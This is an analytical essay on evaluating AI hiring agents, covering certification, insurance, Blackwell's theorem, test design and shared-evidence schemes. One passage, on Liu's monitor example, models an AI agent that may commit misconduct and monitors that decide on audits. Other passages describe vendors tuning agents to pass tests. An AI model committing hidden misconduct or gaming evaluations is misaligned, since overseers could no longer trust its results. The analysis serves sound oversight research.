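Misreading the certificate could hurt the recruiter most, because a trust label can make people accept more recommendations, right or wrong. An employer might therefore do better to leave the label off the recruiter's screen and show which CVs to open. Mindgard notes that an AIUC-1 certificate does not by itself show a regulator compliance with the EU's AI Act, although some of the same evidence may be useful for both. The certificate also gives the vendor no presumption of conformity, which comes from following a harmonized standard.

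### What an insurance price adds

An AIUC-1 certificate does not include insurance. Mindgard explains that insurance is a separate product, which a company may buy after certification. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a guide from a software vendor, instead describes the standard as backed by insurance and says that meeting it "carries a financial guarantee". An employer should ask whether the agent's vendor has a policy, whose losses it covers, which claims it excludes and how much it will pay.

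If there is an insurance policy, its price contains information that a certificate lacks, since a certificate shows only that an agent passed. Suppose an insurer expects one claim a year for every 50 employers that use the hiring agent, at an average cost of $250,000. The expected loss is $5,000 per employer, and the insurer might charge $8,000 to cover its costs and profit. If it charges $25,000 for the same cover with a rival agent that also passed, it probably expects more claims or is less sure how many to expect.

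The comparison works only if the policies have the same limits and exclusions. Insurers also have few past claims involving AI agents, so their early prices will depend partly on judgment. An insurer may charge more because it knows little about the product, or less because it wants to win customers in a new market.

Even an accurate insurance price leaves out harms for which nobody files a claim. Suppose that, across all its customers, the agent handles 100,000 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 4 in 1,000, the limit in the vendor's safety case. If each of these 400 people loses $20,000 in wages, they lose $8 million in total. Most will never learn that the agent made a mistake. If two sue and receive $100,000 each, the insurer pays $200,000, or 2.5% of the applicants' losses. Halving the error rate would save applicants $4 million and the insurer perhaps $100,000.

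Insurance gives better protection against a leak of applicants' files, because breach laws often require companies to notify the people affected, and the costs quickly reach the company. But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If one faulty update exposes the files of 500 employers, the losses could far exceed that limit, and the premium reflects only the losses below it.

An employer could make the premium reflect some of the hidden harm by asking for a policy that pays for re-reading old applications whenever a test finds a fault in the agent. The insurer would then pay for the agent's mistakes even if no applicant sued, so it would have a reason to find out how often the agent makes them.

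## Testing whether one evaluation can serve every party

The employer, the regulator and the applicant would each find gaps in the hiring agent's certificate, so a single, fuller evaluation might serve all three. They could then share its cost and compare agents on the same evidence. In the early 1950s, statisticians worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone, whatever they have to decide.

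### Blackwell's theorem

Under Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise or merging results, which statisticians call *garbling*. For example, an employer that knows the agent discarded 12 of 1,000 qualified applicants in a test can work out whether it stayed under a 2% limit, but couldn't work out the number discarded from knowing only that it stayed under the limit.

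Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out the theorem in symbols. Let Q be a table with a row for each possible state of the world and a column for each possible test result. Each entry is the probability of that result in that state, so every row adds up to 1. Let P be a similar table for another test. P is a garbling of Q if there is a table M, with no negative entries and with rows that add up to 1, such that

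QM = P

Each row of M gives the probabilities of reporting each of P's results after seeing one of Q's. The value of a test to someone who chooses the best action a after each result s is

V(Q) = Σₛ maxₐ Σₜ p(t) × Q(t, s) × u(a, t)

where p(t) is the prior probability of state t and u(a, t) is the payoff from action a in that state. According to the theorem, V(Q) is at least V(P) for every set of payoffs and prior probabilities if and only if P is a garbling of Q.

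If P is a garbling of Q, anyone who has Q can use M to generate P's results and then act as a reader of P would, so they can do at least as well. If P is not a garbling of Q, then P allows some pattern of actions across the states that Q does not. The patterns that Q allows form a convex set, so a plane separates them from this pattern. The numbers that define the plane can serve as payoffs in a decision for which P is worth more than Q.

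Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the easy direction of the equivalence, but the other direction only for two possible states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for tests with finitely many outcomes, and extended it to all other tests. The condition is strict and, as Liang points out, generally leaves two tests unranked.

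### An employer and a regulator who need different tests

Suppose a hiring agent is equally likely to be good, useless or dangerous. A useless agent wastes recruiters' time. A dangerous one fills posts quickly but discriminates in ways that rarely cost the employer anything. The employer decides whether to deploy the agent and the regulator decides whether to permit it, each with these payoffs:

| | Good | Useless | Dangerous |
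|---|---|---|---|
| Employer deploys | 10 | −5 | 8 |
| Regulator permits | 10 | 1 | −30 |
| Either refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no test, the employer deploys the agent and expects (10 − 5 + 8)/3, or 4.33. The regulator would expect to lose by permitting it, so it refuses and gets 0. The table shows what each can expect after different tests, assuming for now that neither decision affects the other:

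| What the test reveals | Employer's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.33 | 0 |
| Whether the agent is useless | 6 | 0.33 |
| Whether it is dangerous | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Whether it is good | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Which of the three it is | 6 | 3.67 |

The test for uselessness lets the employer avoid the loss of 5, so its expected payoff is (10 + 8)/3, or 6. But the test doesn't help the regulator tell good agents from dangerous ones. The regulator would lose 10 on average by permitting an agent that could be either, so it permits only useless agents. The test for danger gives the regulator the information it needs, but it is worthless to the employer, which would deploy the agent whatever the result.

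A single pass mark for good agents also doesn't help the employer, although it looks like a fair compromise. An agent that fails is either useless or dangerous, but deploying it still gives the employer an average payoff of 1.5, so an employer that cared only about its own payoff would deploy it anyway.

Neither the test for uselessness nor the test for danger is a garbling of the other. A "not dangerous" result covers both good and useless agents, and no amount of processing can separate them afterwards. The full result can produce either test. To get the test for uselessness, M merges "good" and "dangerous":

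| Full result | Chance of reporting "useless" | Chance of reporting "not useless" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 1 |

The full result is no more useful to either party than the test that party prefers. Its extra detail becomes valuable when one evaluation has to serve both parties. That detail can come from two separate tests, because an agent that passes both the test for uselessness and the test for danger must be good.

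Noise also reduces a test's value. If the test for danger gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the regulator's expected payoff falls from 3.67 to 2.30.

The recruiter and the applicant are harder to include because they need to know about particular applications rather than the agent as a whole. The theorem compares sources of information about the same set of states. To cover these two parties, each state would have to specify the right answer for every application, and an evaluator who knew all of those answers would already have done the work the agent is meant to do.

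### The limits of a single informativeness score

A buyer might still hope to rank tests by a general score for how much they reveal. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives an example in which such a ranking fails. An AI agent may be honest or may engage in one of two kinds of misconduct, all equally likely. Two monitors each give either a red or a blue signal:

| Chance of a red signal | Honest | Misconduct of kind 1 | Misconduct of kind 2 |
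|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Monitor B | 50% | 40% | 73% |

Monitor A's signals separate every pair of states better than monitor B's do, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose someone has to choose between letting the agent continue, which has a payoff of 2 if the agent is honest, and auditing it, which has a payoff of 1 if it is not. The expected payoff is 0.67 with monitor A, no better than with no monitor, and 0.71 with monitor B.

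Monitor A distinguishes the two kinds of misconduct well. But its chance of a red signal averages 50% across them, the same as for an honest agent, so the signal gives no reason to suspect misconduct in general. An investigator who already knew that the agent had misbehaved would prefer monitor A. Liu also proves that more observations from both monitors never make A at least as good as B for every decision. A published ranking of monitors could therefore mislead a buyer even if every score in it were correct.

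### Readers with limited attention

The theorem assumes that people can study a result without effort and interpret it correctly. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) examines what a well-meaning adviser should disclose to a reader who finds it effortful to process information. If there are only two possible states, the adviser should disclose everything. With three or more, the reader may focus their limited attention on the wrong distinction, so the adviser can sometimes improve the reader's decision by leaving something out.

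In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain", and answers closer to the right one score higher. If paying attention takes the student little effort, the teacher should disclose everything. If it takes somewhat more effort, the teacher should present some true or false statements as uncertain. If it takes even more, the teacher should make some uncertain statements look true or false. The student then pays closer attention to what remains and scores better on average.

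This supports giving a recruiter a short instruction about which CVs to open rather than a list of every error rate, but it doesn't justify withholding the full results from a regulator with staff to read them. The model also assumes that the adviser wants the reader to decide well, but a vendor writing its own summary may want to make a sale.

The best way to present a result can also depend on what the reader will use it for. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They all saw output from the same AI model, which was 94% accurate. Some saw its original, overly cautious probabilities, some saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and the rest saw only its answers.

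When the participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better at judging how certain to be. Their calibration error fell by about a third, but their accuracy improved no more than the other groups'. An employer deciding how much to trust the model would want the adjusted probabilities, while a teacher training novices would do better with the cautious ones.

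Another way to save readers' attention is to combine many results into one average, but this hides who produced each result. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) studies how much worse off this leaves readers. Suppose one tester in ten can reliably tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, the other nine guess, and the two kinds of agent are equally common. A reader who sees the verdicts of ten randomly chosen testers, and knows which testers are reliable, can be right about 83% of the time. With only the totals, the reader would be right about 62% of the time and would need nearly 90 verdicts to reach 83%.

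Immorlica and colleagues prove that more data can always make up for not knowing which source produced each result if there are two states and two possible results, no source is systematically misleading, and the average source is at least slightly informative. If some sources mislead, they can cancel out the honest ones, and more data may not help. A common evaluation that averages several testers' results should therefore also publish each tester's results under that tester's name.

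### Secrets that restrict who can see the results

The theorem ranks sources of information, but the law or a contract may prevent some parties from seeing the best one. A full evaluation of the hiring agent could contain applicants' CVs, the vendor's designs and test questions that the evaluator wants to reuse. Publishing them would harm the applicants, help the vendor's competitors and make the test unreliable for future use.

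The regulator could see everything and publish only part of it. In the worked example, announcing that the agent isn't dangerous wouldn't help the employer, who needs to know whether the agent is useless. The published part therefore has to include what its readers need to know.

Sometimes the result has to stay secret. US bank examiners give each bank a rating but don't publish it, partly because a bad rating could prompt depositors to withdraw their money and make the bank fail. Publishing a bad rating for a hiring agent is much less risky in this way, because customers might leave the vendor but nobody else would lose savings.

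### Vendors that respond to the test

The theorem also assumes the agent is fixed, but a vendor can change it to pass. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models someone deciding whether to approve, reject or keep testing a candidate, such as a new employee or a firm facing a regulator. Bad candidates can imitate good ones, at a cost.

A more intensive test gives bad candidates more reason to imitate good ones. Once they do, the tester can no longer tell them apart, so the tester has to limit how intensive the test is. In the model, the tester usually looks for proof of quality or proof of failure, but not both. Looking for proof of quality identifies good candidates sooner and keeps bad ones waiting, while looking for proof of failure does the reverse. A regulator that tests hiring agents only for faults may therefore delay good vendors.

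Cetemen and Dilmé assume that good behaviour during the test has no value in itself. This assumption fits a vendor that trains its agent on the test questions. It doesn't fit a vendor that passes by repairing the agent's file reader, because that repair helps applicants.

In other models, too, the most informative test is not always the best. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes earlier research in which the best defence against falsified results is a pass mark above the level the tester actually needs. In some cases, the tester does better by setting a less informative task.

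A common evaluation increases the reward for gaming. Suppose that tuning an agent to one test costs the vendor $2 million and that passing is worth $500,000 in each of ten countries. Tuning the agent to a test that only one country uses would lose $1.5 million, but tuning it to a test that all ten accept would earn $3 million. The body that runs the common test can reduce this incentive by replacing the questions often enough that the vendor has to keep paying to retune the agent.

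### Payoffs that change when others see the result

The theorem is about a single decision-maker whose payoffs don't depend on who else has the information. According to *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014), the economist Jack Hirshleifer was the first to observe that more information can worsen market outcomes. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that a participant can be better off with a noisier source, because everyone may react to a change in what people know.

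Both effects matter in the hiring example if the employer may deploy only what the regulator permits. Suppose the employer and the regulator see the same results. The test for uselessness, which was worth most to the employer, now gives the employer nothing, because the regulator permits only the agents that the employer doesn't want. The test for danger gives the employer 1.67, and the full result gives it 3.33.

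Now suppose the evaluator mislabels 30% of dangerous agents as good. This garbles the full result, so it can't help a single decision-maker. The regulator still gains slightly, on average, by permitting agents labelled "good", so it permits them all, including the mislabelled ones. The employer's expected payoff rises to 4.13, while the regulator's falls from 3.67 to 0.67. An employer or vendor that helps to design a common evaluation may therefore prefer a less accurate test for danger.

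Publishing a result can also discourage people from gathering their own evidence. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) presents a model in which decision-makers acquire less private information when a policymaker provides more public information. This saves them money, but an employer that skips its own trial because of a good published result may never find out that the AI agent misreads the licences its applicants usually hold.

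### Company accounts and bank returns

Company accounts are probably the best-known evaluation with many different readers. International standards help make them comparable by having companies treat similar transactions the same way, as the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework* explains. Investors can then compare two companies without asking either for figures.

Standard-setters still had to choose which readers to serve. AASB's *The objective of general purpose financial reporting*, the Australian version of the framework, lists the primary users as investors, lenders and other creditors. Many of them cannot require a company to give them information directly, so they have to rely on published accounts. For non-profit organizations, the Australian text also includes donors, taxpayers and people who receive services and may need to decide whether they can keep relying on them.

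The accounts don't meet everyone's needs. IAS Plus' *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting 2018* says that users also have to consult other sources, and that regulators may find accounts useful but are not the primary users. Bank supervisors collect their own information. US banks file quarterly "call reports", and EU banks file regular returns on matters such as capital and liquidity. An investor may mainly want to know whether a bank will make a profit, while the bank's supervisor also needs to know whether it could pay its depositors if they all wanted their money at once.

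By the accountants' reasoning, a public report on a hiring agent should be written first for applicants and small employers, because a regulator can demand its own tests and a large customer can bargain for them. Investors can pay analysts to read accounts for them, but few applicants could pay for similar help, so the report would be more useful to them if a regulator or campaign group also interpreted it.

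### Medicines: approval and payment

Two agencies can reach different decisions from largely the same evidence without either making a mistake. In June 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its two main trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. The FDA used a faster procedure, accelerated approval, because the drug reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

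In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Medicare has to decide whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary" for its patients, so a likely but unproven benefit could be enough to let a company sell a drug but not enough for Medicare to cover it. The manufacturer announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

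A single verdict would have forced the agencies to adopt the same standard, which would have either kept the drug from patients willing to pay for it themselves, if it was strict, or committed public money to an uncertain treatment, if it was lenient. Separate decisions avoided both outcomes but left patients with a drug that the government allowed but mostly would not pay for.

EU member states have begun to assess the clinical evidence on some new medicines jointly, though they still make their own decisions. They started in January 2025 with cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and plan to include other new medicines by 2030. National authorities specify beforehand what evidence they need, for example which existing treatment the medicine should be compared with. The company then submits one file for the joint assessment, and member states may not ask it for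 the same evidence again.

The joint report describes the medicine's effects and how certain they are, but each country decides whether to pay for the medicine. One country may already have a good treatment, and another may be unable to afford the new one. The arrangement works only if the file contains the evidence every country needs. Countries that use different standard treatments need different comparisons, so a shared assessment can become large, and it will lack any comparison that nobody requested.

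### Three designs for evaluating agents

The parties involved with the hiring agent could all accept one evaluation and its verdict, each run their own evaluation, or share the evidence and judge it separately.

| | One common evaluation | Separate evaluations | Shared evidence, separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Highest | Low for testing, plus the cost of each judgment |
| Duplication | Almost none | Parties repeat many of the same tests | Mostly limited to local checks |
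| Comparability | Same tests and same pass mark | Poor unless testers agree on definitions | Same tests, but different pass marks |
| Gaming | One valuable target, which a well-funded body can keep changing | The vendor has to fool several testers | One main target, plus local checks the vendor hasn't seen |
| Whose questions get left out | Those of parties with no say in the pass mark | Those of parties that can't pay for a test | Those that nobody raised before testing |

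**One common evaluation** has a strong case because it would save expert time. Suppose 500 employers use the agent and each would need 750 trials, with five minutes of expert checking per trial. Testing separately would take them 31,250 hours, while a common test of the same size would take 62.5. A common evaluator could also use the time saved to run tests too large for any single employer. For example, 25 employers could pool the 18,750 applications needed to test the 0.4% limit for people who qualified abroad.

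A single verdict works best when the parties want the same thing. The vendor, employer, regulator and applicant would all be worse off if the agent sent medical records to strangers, so they could probably agree on a pass mark for that. They are less likely to agree on how many qualified people an agent may reject to save recruiters' time. Whoever sets that pass mark decides whose losses count, and applicants may have no say in it. As the worked example shows, the employer may also ignore a pass mark that doesn't cover what it wants to know.

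Separate evaluations let each party test for what it needs to know. They also make it harder for a vendor to hide a fault, because testers who use different methods are unlikely to all miss it. An employer can use its own confidential applications to test the agent, and a regulator can use questions the vendor has never seen.

Some of this advantage disappears if the testers buy the same attacks from the same supplier, because they will miss the same faults. Employers may also define "qualified" differently, which makes their error rates impossible to compare. The vendor has to answer 500 sets of questions and will probably pass the cost on. Applicants fare worst, because they can't commission a test and would need a group such as Privacy International to run one for them.

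Blackwell's theorem gives the most support to **shared evidence with separate judgments**, because each party can extract the result it needs from a sufficiently detailed record. Liu makes the same point about monitoring logs. An organization can make a detailed log less informative, but the new log may not support every decision that the original would. The evaluator should therefore keep the result for each test application, including the agent's decision, the experts' decisions and the type of applicant. An employer could then calculate the error rate for its own mix of jobs, and a regulator could compare results across groups of applicants.

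Even a detailed record may lack the information needed to answer a question that nobody anticipated. If the evaluator didn't record which applicants had career gaps, for example, nobody can later calculate how the agent treats them without finding that information or running another test. Collecting questions before the evaluation, as the EU does, would help. So would the panel of past applicants proposed earlier or a Common Criteria-style protection profile.

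Employers would still need to check that the shared results apply to them. If each of the 500 employers ran 100 trials on its own applications, the total time, including the common test, would be about 4,200 hours, or 14% of the time needed for fully separate tests. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. This many trials is enough to catch an agent that works badly for a particular employer, but not to prove that it meets the 0.4% limit there. To conclude that it does, the employer has to run more trials or assume that its applicants resemble those in the common test.

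These local checks would also make the evaluation harder to game, because a vendor that trained its agent on the common questions would not have seen each employer's applications. The common evaluator could keep some questions secret for the same reason. To protect privacy, it could publish the counts but give the case files only to regulators and approved researchers. Companies similarly restrict who can read their detailed SOC 2 reports and publish the shorter SOC 3 versions.

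The main weakness of this design is that somebody has to make each judgment. A large employer can analyse the records, but a shop that hires two people a year probably can't. Each party may also assume that another has read the records. For small employers, the regulator could publish a default judgment, such as a list of jobs for which the evidence supports using the agent, and name an official whom applicants can ask to reconsider that judgment.

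For the hiring agent, shared evidence with a common pass mark for faults that harm everyone seems the best of the three options. It would cost far less than separate tests and would let the employer and regulator weigh a wrongful rejection differently. This preference depends on the evaluator seeing the vendor's full results. If the vendor shares only a pass or fail, an employer or regulator that needs to know more will have to run its own tests.
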